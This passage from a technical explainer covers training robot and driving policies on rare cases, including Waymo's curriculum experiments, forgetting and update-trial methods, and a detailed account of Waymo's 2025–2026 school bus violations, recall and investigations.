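If a recording exists, engineers can hide its ending, have the model generate one and compare the two endings. If they can stage the event safely, they can run paired trials, as Choromanski and colleagues did with props. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes another test, in which the same policy drives through the same scenes in a generative simulator and in one rebuilt from recordings, with the traffic and physics software unchanged. Any difference in the driving then comes from the generated images. This test also requires a recording to rebuild the scene.

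Even a recording shows only one reaction to one action. Somebody has probably filmed an elephant on a road, so engineers could use the film to check how a generated elephant looks and walks. But the film wouldn't show how the elephant would have reacted if the car had sounded its horn or reversed. This limit matters most in training, because reinforcement learning involves trying many actions that no recorded driver took.

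Even when nobody has recorded an event or can stage it, engineers can check its simulation for impossible results, such as objects that vanish, distances that differ between camera and lidar, or cars that stop faster than tyres allow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, warns that a video can look perfect and still be physically impossible, and that a model with good scores on fixed videos may drift badly once a policy interacts with it. Consistency checks can't show whether an elephant is more likely to charge or walk away, because both are physically possible.

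Engineers could instead vary the behaviour they are unsure of, as in domain randomisation, and train the policy on elephants that charge, walk away and stand still. A policy that keeps its distance in all three cases depends less on the model simulating any one of them correctly. This protects only against reactions that the model can generate or that an engineer thinks to specify.

Generated scenes also can't show how often a car would crash. Estimating that with importance sampling would require the natural probability of each event, and nobody knows the probability of a tornado crossing a particular freeway or of a driver panicking in a particular way in response. Waymo says in its August post that driving without a human reveals new situations that simulations might "unconsciously smooth over".

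## Training mostly on hard cases: Waymo's curriculum experiments

Simulators and world models can produce any number of dangerous scenes, so engineers have to decide what share of the training set these scenes should make up. Waymo researchers studied this question in two 2022 papers, using recordings from the company's fleet. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) trained a driving policy on a tenth of the recordings and varied which tenth. A plan for which examples a policy trains on, and when, is called a curriculum.

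### Scoring scenes by difficulty

Bronstein and colleagues cut 14,000 hours of recordings into more than five million ten-second segments. Most were uneventful. In a random sample, about half showed no moving road user except the Waymo car. Another quarter showed other traffic that wasn't necessarily close enough to matter.

To find the hard segments, the researchers trained a network to predict from a recording whether a driving program still in development would cause a collision or near miss in a simulation of the same scene. Simulations that Waymo already ran to test its programs supplied 5,600 examples with a bad outcome and 80,000 without. The examples came from several programs in different regions, so the network's score should reflect the difficulty of a scene more than the weaknesses of any one program. The score can't be read as the probability of a bad outcome, because bad outcomes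 were far more common in the examples than on the road.

Bronstein and colleagues sorted the segments by score into ten equal groups and trained policies on different mixtures of these groups. Each policy learned by imitation, using both behaviour cloning and adversarial training, in which a second network learned to tell the policy's driving from the recorded driving while the policy learned to make the two harder to tell apart. The table shows results on 20,000 new segments of ordinary driving, averaged over ten training runs. Route progress is the distance the policy covered divided by the distance the recorded car covered.

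| Training segments | Collisions | Left the road | Left the route | Any of these | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 0.73% | 1.38% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 0.67% | 1.34% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 0.98% | 1.14% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 0.74% | 1.33% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39% | 0.99% | 1.53% | 3.66% | 79.4% |
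| Hardest and easiest tenths | 1.28% | 0.65% | 1.18% | 2.94% | 80.0% |
| Gradual shift to hard segments | 1.25% | 0.74% | 1.19% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it. Gradually shifting the training toward harder cases gave the lowest overall failure rate in the table. This schedule starts with equal shares from all ten difficulty groups and ends with about 35% of samples from the hardest group and 1% from the easiest. It led to about 15% fewer collisions than training on all the data.

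The policy trained only on the hardest tenth of the data did much better on hard segments than the one trained on a random tenth. On easier segments it did about the same or worse, and it was especially likely to leave the road or the route. Adding the easiest tenth to its training set largely fixed this, though it also doubled the amount of data.

In all these tests, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. Bronstein and colleagues also tried a busier set of scenes in which many of the vehicles could react. A policy trained with more than half its samples from the hardest tenth collided in 1.16% of these segments, compared with 1.47% for the random-tenth policy. However, it covered only 75.5% of the route, compared with 84.6%. The researchers don't identify the cause, but excessive caution would produce this pattern.

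### Adding a reward for safety

Because recordings of difficult interactions may contain little good human driving, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Their policy maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the reward R from the policy's own simulated driving, with later rewards discounted by γ. The second is the usual imitation term, calculated on the recordings and weighted by λ. The reward becomes negative when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. At 0.4 metres from another vehicle, for example, the penalty is 0.6 at each step.

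Lu and colleagues used the same difficulty score to select training sets from San Francisco driving. The full set had 6.4 million segments. Two smaller sets came from a separate collection, with 400,000 segments in its hardest 10% and 40,000 in its hardest 1%. They counted collisions and leaving the road as failures.

| Method | Training segments | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, ordinary scenes | Route progress, ordinary scenes |
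|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | All | 9.74% | 4.35% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | Hardest 10% | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Behaviour cloning | Hardest 1% | 7.66% | 6.85% | 94.1% |
| Imitation plus reward | All | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
| Imitation plus reward | Hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |
| Imitation plus reward | Hardest 1% | 3.61% | 3.38% | 75.0% |

With behaviour cloning, training on the hardest 1% raised the failure rate on ordinary scenes by more than half. Part of the increase may come from training on 160 times fewer segments. Bronstein and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing equal-sized tenths of their data.

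The combined method failed about as often on ordinary scenes when trained on the hardest 1% of the data as when trained on all of it, but its route progress fell from 95% to 75%. Both progress figures varied widely across the three training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car cover much more of its route without a major loss of safety.

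The reward helped mainly in hard scenes. In ordinary scenes, the imitation method that Bronstein and colleagues had used failed 2.48% of the time when trained on all the data, less often than any version with the reward. The simulator also caused some of the combined method's failures. In 15 of the 40 failures that the researchers examined, the car had left the recorded path and a replayed vehicle ran into it.

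Newer curricula adjust to the policy as it learns. Mei and colleagues describe several, including one that raises the share of attacks in stages and one that picks scenes by the error in the policy's reward predictions. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), a program replays the scenes from which the current policy seems to have the most to learn. The policy reached 99% success in 77% less time than with domain randomisation. One of the rules for scoring scenes barely beat random selection on average reward, so the choice of rule still mattered.

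### When danger looks too common

A policy trained mostly on dangerous scenes can learn that danger is common. Suppose pedestrians standing at the kerb lean forward in 40% of scenes where they are about to step out and in 2% of the others, which makes leaning 20 times more likely before a step. If one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out, 100,000 such scenes include 40 in which the pedestrian leans forward and steps out, and 1,998 in which the pedestrian leans forward but stays on the kerb. A pedestrian who leans forward therefore has about a 2% chance of stepping out.

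Now suppose engineers build a training set of 2,000 scenes, and the pedestrian steps out in half of them. The cue appears in 400 of the dangerous scenes and 20 of the harmless ones, so the policy learns that a pedestrian who shows the cue has a 95% chance of stepping out. If hard braking is worthwhile only when that chance is above 10%, the policy brakes whenever it detects the cue, and on the road 98% of that braking is unnecessary. The policy also brakes when the cue is absent, because 600 (38%) of the 1,580 training scenes without it are dangerous, so on the road it would brake for every pedestrian at the kerb.

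The 10% threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If gentle slowing is worthwhile at a 1% chance, the car should slow down at the cue regardless of which training set it had. Engineers can write penalties for these mistakes into the reward, where others can examine them. A training set skewed toward hard cases has a similar effect, but nobody has chosen how large that effect is.

The usual correction is to weight each scene by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the training set, as importance sampling does for crash rates:

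weight of a dangerous scene = 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002

weight of a harmless scene = 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998

The 400 dangerous scenes with the cue then count as 0.8 scenes and the 20 harmless ones as about 40, so the policy learns that a scene with the cue has a 0.8/40.8, or about 2%, chance of being dangerous.

The correction works only if engineers know how often pedestrians really step out. If they wrongly believed that one in 100 does, the corrected chance would be 17% and the policy would still brake at the cue. Weighting also can't correct for a biased choice of harmless scenes. Suppose the engineers kept only those that looked alarming, and 40% of them contained the cue. After weighting, the policy would learn that the chance of a pedestrian stepping out after the cue is 0.1%, the same as for any pedestrian at the kerb, and would ignore a useful warning.

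Weighting the samples to correct for the tilt toward hard cases can also remove its benefit. In one experiment, Bronstein and colleagues drew more samples from the groups where the policy's training loss was highest, and soon at least 75% came from the hardest tenth. Without weights, the policy collided in 1.06% of ordinary segments, the lowest rate in the study. With full weights it collided in 1.99%, more than a policy trained on a random tenth of the data. If the other nine groups shared the remaining 25% equally, each of their segments would count 27 times as much as a hard one, so a few easy segments could dominate a training step. Results with weights varied, though. With a milder tilt, full weights gave a collision rate of 1.63%, and a variant that departed slightly from them gave 1.16%.

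Engineers can check for needless braking by testing the policy on harmless scenes that resemble the dangerous ones. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes such a test for a planner trained on both its old data and generated attacks. The researchers had made each attack by editing a recorded scene, so the unedited recording was a harmless version of it. They ran the planner on 559 of these recordings, counted how often it braked harder than 3 metres per second squared, and compared the distance it travelled with the human driver's.

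### Losing old skills

Adding rare cases to a policy that already works risks catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured the effect on real robot arms. They trained π0.5, the model F4R also started from, on five one-armed tasks in turn, with 500 demonstrations of each. They did the same with five two-armed tasks and 300 demonstrations of each. Scores run from 0 to 100, with credit for completing part of a task.

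After training on the fifth one-armed task, pushing a box, the robot scored 85 on that task but zero on hanging a cup on a rack. A model trained only on the cup task scored 97.5. The robot averaged 31.4 across the five one-armed tasks and 38.3 across the two-armed tasks.

The remedy is replay, which means mixing some old data into the new training. When Zhu and colleagues drew one training batch in five from stored demonstrations, the average rose to 97.2 in both series. By the end, the store held only 4% of the demonstrations of each earlier task, or 20 for a one-armed task. Even a store a tenth of that size prevented forgetting on average.

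How often the old data appeared mattered more. When one batch in 20 was old data, performance on earlier tasks fell by 21 points on average, and at one in ten it fell by nearly nine. At one in two, the robot kept its old skills but learned new ones less well. One batch in five was also too few when the researchers alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, because training on one-armed tasks taught the policy to keep the other arm still. They had to raise the share to 30% and draw two-armed examples twice as often. An engineer who adds a rare case may also need to find out which old skill it conflicts with.

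Large pretrained models forget less than small ones, but only when they also retrain on some old data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compared both kinds on series of simulated tasks. With 2% of the old data replayed, the large models' success on earlier tasks fell by 10 to 20 percentage points on average, and the small ones' by 40 to 50. Without replay, the large models lost 56 to 76 points. A penalty on changing the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks barely reduced forgetting. The skills hadn't vanished completely, since a little more training on an old task quickly restored the model's ability to do it.

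Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests understate forgetting because the tasks resemble each other and may overlap with the model's pre-training data. Their own results support this only modestly. Without replay, their real robot arms lost 69 to 81 points, not much more than the simulated ones, and replay worked at least as well on the real arms as in simulation. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured performance differently.

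### Limiting how far the policy moves

Another safeguard is to restrict how much training can change the policy. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained a model with seven billion parameters on a series of simulated tasks by reinforcement learning, without replaying any old data. They froze the original parameters and added a small trainable correction, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA):

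W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is a frozen table of parameters, and the correction is the product of two much thinner tables, B and A. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table, B and A with a thickness of 32 have 256,000 parameters in total, instead of the 16 million in a full table. Hu and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Success at the end | Average loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
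| Full recipe | 81.2% | 0.3 points |
| Imitation in place of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 points |
| All parameters trainable | 7.3% | 40.9 points |
| Small network | 13.1% | 11.4 points |

The small network lost few points only because it had learned little. Hu and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the source of the training actions. Imitation raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did, even if the policy almost never did it before. Reinforcement learning only raises or lowers the probability of actions the policy itself tried, so the policy moves away from its old behaviour gradually. Some engineers add an explicit penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the earlier Video PreTraining system, whose training collapsed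 when researchers removed such a penalty.

To see why size helps, Hu and colleagues measured how strongly a new task interferes with old ones:

E = Σ f_d g_d² / Σ g_d², summed over all parameters d

Here g_d measures how strongly the new task pushes parameter d, and f_d measures how sensitive the old tasks are to that parameter, scaled to at most 1. E was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one, so training the large model mostly changed parameters that the old tasks hardly depended on.

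Reinforcement learning changes a robot's behavior slowly, which protects old skills but makes it harder to learn new ones. When a rare case requires a new skill, the robot needs a demonstration, as with Recap and F4R, and training on demonstrations caused the worst forgetting in these experiments. Replay therefore matters most when reinforcement learning alone can't fix the failure.

### Memorising a few incidents

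Rare failures supply few training examples, so a policy may learn their incidental details. For *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and 100 of putting dishes in a rack, with each task demonstrated in a single place. After ordinary fine-tuning, a real arm succeeded 70% to 80% of the time in that place, but 30% to 50% of the time with different objects, backgrounds or camera positions.

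High benchmark scores can hide the same weakness. According to *PREM* (2026), π0.5 succeeds in 96.9% of trials on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, but in 25.7% when the objects start in different positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% on the standard test largely to rote memorisation. A driving policy trained on a few recordings of the Phoenix pickup could similarly learn to respond only to that tow truck or junction, and still pass a test that replays the collision.

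Yadav and colleagues reduced memorisation by averaging the parameters from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after

With α = 0.5, a parameter that training moved from 0.2 to 0.6 ends up at 0.4. In changed settings, the averaged policy succeeded nearly 80% of the time with the whiteboard and more than 60% with the dishes. It also did as well as the original on 44 other real-world tasks, used to check whether it had kept its old skills. If α is too small, the policy can't do the new task at all, so the researchers chose it by testing a few values in one changed setting. Using this method for a rare failure therefore requires at least one variation of the incident to test on.

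Averaging worked better when the original model had trained on more varied data, which suggests that averaging recovers general skill the model already had. It may help less with events unlike anything in that data.

### Wrong labels among the hard cases

A wrong label can make an easy sample look hard, because the model's correct prediction counts as an error. Choosing samples by the model's error therefore concentrates wrong labels. If 1% of clips are mislabeled and all of them land in the hardest tenth, 10% of that tenth is mislabeled. This may be one reason picking the tracks that Waymo's vehicle detector handled worst did no better than picking at random. Bronstein and colleagues' difficulty score is less vulnerable to wrong labels, since it predicts simulated collisions rather than error against a label.

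*Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (2026) aims to find the few recordings of automatic emergency braking (AEB) in which the brakes came on late or for no reason. Some of these events are mislabeled. To filter out the errors, the researchers deliberately label some known late and false events as correct and measure how strongly the model's output conflicts with those labels. They then discard samples whose original labels conflict with the model's output to a similar degree. A stricter cutoff removes more errors but also more valuable borderline cases.

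Filters can also discard the cases that engineers want. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) examines an automatic filter for pictures of people on construction sites and finds signs that it rejects one group of poses more than others. The labels used to check the filter were unreliable, so the researchers needed other measurements to support the finding. If such a filter dropped most pictures of crouching workers, a robot would have few examples of them, however many pictures it had collected.

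### Trying an update before adopting it: ROBO-COP

None of these safeguards guarantees a better policy, so engineers also need a way to reject an update. ROBO-COP, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, tests each new policy on the job before adopting it. A vision-language model runs the robot, using either scripted movements or π0.5. Other models split the recordings into skills and keep the successful ones, including those from failed attempts. For example, a correct grasp can become training data even if the robot later dropped the cup.

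A language model decides when the data justify training. ROBO-COP then fine-tunes a candidate from the original π0.5 with LoRA, using all the data so far, and tries it for a set number of attempts. The old policy stays available as a fallback. Two of the conditions for adoption are

success of candidate ≥ b − δ_task

r_c(s) ≥ r_inc(s) − δ_skill, for each skill s that earlier updates added

Here b is the current policy's recent success rate on the task, r_c and r_inc are the rates at which the candidate and the current policy complete skill s, and the two δs are tolerances. Another model checks whether the candidate has improved at the skills that prompted the update. After a decision, ROBO-COP marks as unverified its stored advice against using π0.5, because the advice may describe a policy no longer in use.

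Zhang and colleagues ran 100 learning attempts on each of ten simulated tasks, then tested each task from 50 new starting positions. The average success rate was 73.8% with ROBO-COP, 64.8% with the same system when its policy was frozen, and 65.8% with training every 30 attempts and every update adopted. ROBO-COP rejected five of its 12 candidate updates.

The update accounts for only part of the gain. ROBO-COP led the frozen version by 11.3 points on the six tasks where it adopted a new policy. It also led by 5.5 points on the four tasks where it kept the original policy, and there the two systems differed only in their experience and stored advice.

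On the three tasks that π0.5 could already do alone, ROBO-COP scored 80.0%, compared with 89.3% for the frozen version. ROBO-COP had adopted updates on two of the three tasks. The difference could be chance, because each system had only one learning run per task, but the trial could also have let a harmful update through.

On real robots, success across three tasks rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. The whole gain came from one task, moving a pot's lid and contents, where successes rose from seven to 14 in 20 attempts. ROBO-COP rejected the update on another task and did not train on the third, and success on both stayed at 40%. When the researchers forced an update on the third task without the trial, success fell to 20%.

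The trial on the real robots consisted of only ten attempts. A candidate whose success rate had dropped from 40% to 20% would still succeed in at least four of ten attempts about 12% of the time, enough to meet the first condition even with no tolerance. The second condition skips any skill that the candidate has used too few times to judge, and these will often be the rare skills. If an update introduces a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, ten attempts will miss it 99% of the time. Waymo's regression with stopped school buses illustrates the same difficulty on the larger scale of a fleet.

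## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Drivers near an American school bus must stop and wait while children get on and off. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars increasingly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, traces this to a software release dated 20 August 2025. This regression came from a change to software that wasn't specific to school buses.

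### How two features combined

The August release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software already had a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. Together they produced this sequence:

1. The car slows or stops for a school bus with active signals, as it should.
2. The prediction software estimates what the bus and the other vehicles intend to do.
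3. From these estimates, the software works out whether the car is in the way of a priority vehicle, which may be the school bus itself.
4. If it is, the car drives on to clear the way, although the bus's signals are still active.

The third step had not caused this problem at school bus stops until the prediction method changed. With the new method, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was an obstruction. Waymo doesn't explain in the filing what the new predictions got wrong. The software may have wrongly predicted that the bus was about to pull away, in which case making room for it would have been a sensible response.

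The cars had always had to predict what school buses would do, and the feature for priority vehicles had operated around them before. Separate tests of the prediction software and this older feature could easily have missed the fault. A mistake about a few stationary buses would barely change the software's average error over all road users, and the older feature would have done well in a test that used the old predictions. Testing every combination takes much more work, because software with 200 features has 19,900 pairs of features.

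Even a test of the complete software at school bus stops could miss an occasional fault. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the cars fail to stop in fewer than one in 1,000.

Waymo says it changed the software's priorities so that clearing the way no longer ranks above staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This blocks the fourth step whatever the prediction software calculates, so another change to the predictions shouldn't bring the same fault back. But the fix works only if the car recognises that the signals are active. The update also included other improvements around school buses, which Waymo doesn't specify, and it is unclear whether any involved retraining.

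### Eight weeks from the first known event to the fix

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. In October its engineers looked into a rising rate of such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send it out as a hotfix, without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

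Waymo's safety board then decided on 2 December to issue a recall, which the company filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned and had already updated all of them, so the recall required no further repairs. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

NHTSA had started its own investigation on 17 October because of a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. That event also happened on 22 September, but NHTSA describes it differently. The car approached from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off on the right. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and the flashing lights and stop sign weren't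 visible from there. If so, the car may have driven on because it couldn't see the signals, which is a different fault from the one in the recall.

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on every bus that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Its bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* explains that the district found the violations when it reviewed its recordings after the Georgia incident. These cameras are a useful check on a fleet's own monitoring because they don't depend on the car's software.

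The district wrote to Waymo in late October, and on 5 November the company replied that it had made software updates. On 20 November the district sent a second letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district had by then counted 19 violations since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's reply. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

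The district demanded that Waymo stop operating in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Some or all of the five cars that committed violations after 5 November may still have been running the old software. The latest of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so the five violations don't prove that the fix failed. Knowing which software version each car had would settle the question, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for this information.

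### Violations the recall does not explain

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but the Austin district alone counted 19 violations over the same autumn, so Waymo's count leaves out at least seven of them. Some of those may not have led to a citation. Others may have had another cause or happened before mid-September, when few cars had the August release.

Videos that NewsNation's Austin affiliate obtained suggest that other causes played a part. In some, the car stopped briefly and then drove around the bus, which fits the recall. In others, the car passed the first of the bus's two stop arms before stopping abruptly beside the bus, which looks more like recognising the signals too late than deciding to make way.

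Atlanta's school district counted six cases between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). If the first was in May, it happened about three months before the August release. The regression probably made an existing weakness worse, so removing it would not have eliminated the violations.

Waymo's robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses illegally after 17 November. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports an incident in Austin on 1 December and quotes the school district's police chief as saying the changes had not resolved the problem. The district's total had reached 24 incidents by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another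 event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March 2026.

The rate of violations in Austin may have fallen. Excluding holidays, there were about six weeks of school between 17 November and mid-January. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been about nine violations in that time, but the district's total rose by five. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because if violations occur independently, there would be five or fewer about 12% of the time even at the earlier rate. The comparison also doesn't account for any change in how many cars Waymo had in Austin.

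### Half a day in a parking lot

Waymo and the school district also tried to collect better data. In mid-December the district brought some of its buses to a parking lot for half a day so that Waymo could record them, Aarian Marshall reported in WIRED in March 2026. Waymo said the two had collected data together on "various light patterns and conditions", according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

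A parking lot is a good place to test whether the cars can detect a school bus's signals. Staff can switch the lights on and off and extend the stop arm at known times, so they know the correct label for every image. They can repeat this from many distances and angles and with different bus models. If the software misses one model's lights or confuses two flashing patterns, these tests can reveal it in minutes, while ordinary driving might take weeks to produce enough examples.

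An empty lot is a poor place to study the rest of the problem. On a street, other vehicles pass between the car and the bus, trees and vans hide the stop arm, and a car may meet the bus from a side road, as in Atlanta. The recall fault depended on the software's estimate of whether the car was in someone's way. An empty lot might never trigger that fault, so a car could detect every light correctly there and still drive past a stopped bus in traffic. Half a day also covers only a small range of weather and sunlight.

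The January violations came about four weeks after the session, which left little time to label the recordings and then retrain, test and release the software. Waymo said in January that it was still reviewing what it had learned, so the violations don't show that the session was useless.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. Its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstruct one of these violations from video.

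At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, between the bus and the Waymo car.

The Waymo car sent the company's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car drove past. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

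The November fix would probably not have helped. It keeps the car stopped for a school bus with active signals, and the worker had just answered that there were none. As in the violations in the recall, the car stopped and then drove on, but the cause was different. An engineer who sorted violations by what the car did would group this one with those and might try to repair the wrong part.

The car had done the harder part of the job by stopping and sending the right question. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that the cars use remote workers for situations they can't handle on their own, according to School Bus Fleet. The workers' mistakes therefore add to the system's error rate. If the cars sent this question in 5% of their encounters with active school buses, and workers wrongly answered "No" in 1% of those cases, one encounter in 2,000 would end in a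 violation even with no software errors.

The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in cost. If a worker wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits for no reason, but a wrong "No" may send it past children. Suppose passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about one in 1,000. If half the buses it asks about are active, and workers are right 99% of the time either way, the chance after one "No" is

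P(active | "No") = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.01

That is ten times too high. Two independent "No" answers would lower it to about one in 10,000, but two people watching the same unclear video are likely to make the same mistake. Waiting for a better view may be safer than asking a second person.

The NTSB's preliminary findings don't cover what the worker could see or how long they had to reply. In its information request, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed, and to provide video of any assistance given.

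If engineers later trained on such answers, the "No" would be a wrong label on the kind of rare scene that a data engine is built to find. Recap, the training method for π*0.6, marks every human correction as good, so a driving policy trained that way would learn from this answer that it should have gone. Waymo hasn't said whether it trains on its remote workers' answers.

The NTSB is also investigating the other Austin violations, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. It has not yet determined a probable cause. The investigation began in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

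### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said it had updated every car. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is confidential.

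A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that doesn't establish failure either, because the period after it was much longer. The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known event, and about 36 weeks of school followed before the query. If one incident a week had happened before the fix and one every four weeks after it, NHTSA would have counted eight before and nine after, even though the rate had fallen by three quarters.

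NHTSA's investigation was also broader than the recall. Its information request included any case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop arm out or was preparing to load or unload. The recall covered only cases in which the car slowed or stopped and then drove on to avoid blocking another vehicle. Some later incidents may therefore have causes that the fix was not meant to address, as on 12 January. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of incidents with each cause before and after it.

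Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If correct, this is better evidence of progress than anything from the previous winter. April to early November includes about 20 weeks of school, in which Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations at the autumn 2025 rate. By the rule of three, zero violations in 20 weeks implies a rate below about one every seven weeks, provided the district's cameras and ticketing worked as before. Violations had continued for four months after the hotfix, so most of this improvement probably came from later changes.

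### Compared with human drivers

In January, Peña told CBS News that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, and that the company was confident they perform better around school buses than human drivers do. Peña had made a similar claim about the November updates in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

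Human drivers set a low standard for stopping at school buses. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January weren't Waymo's. The Austin district mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations to drivers of all kinds in the first months of the school year. School Bus Fleet cites an estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes a year nationwide.

These counts don't show whether Waymo's cars were more likely than other drivers to pass a stopped school bus illegally, because nobody has published what share of the vehicles that met one were Waymo's. Waymo's 19 violations were about one in 350 of Austin's total. If its cars also made up one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, they were about as likely as other drivers to pass it illegally. If they made up one in 1,000, they were nearly three times as likely, and if they made up one in 100, less than a third as likely.

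NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo car had come across a stopped school bus. That count, ideally split by software version, is the right denominator for Waymo's cars. "Thousands of encounters" can't replace it, because an encounter could mean any meeting with a school bus, including one that is moving with its signals off. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers also requires the same count for human drivers on the same streets.

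The lack of collisions is only partly reassuring. Waymo argues that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while driving past a bus. But Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January and Atlanta six, and 30 passes without a collision are too few to rule out a collision rate as high as about one in ten passes.

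## Waymo's robotaxis, floods and closed freeway lanes

A robot may mishandle a rare situation because it fails to recognise it, or because it recognises it but responds wrongly, and the two faults need different fixes. Waymo's cars had both faults in the spring of 2026, on a flooded road and at freeway roadworks.

### A flood the car had detected

On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded lane during extreme weather. Nobody was hurt, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but it didn't stop. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles under NHTSA recall 26E026 and described this behaviour in its filing as a defect on higher-speed roads.

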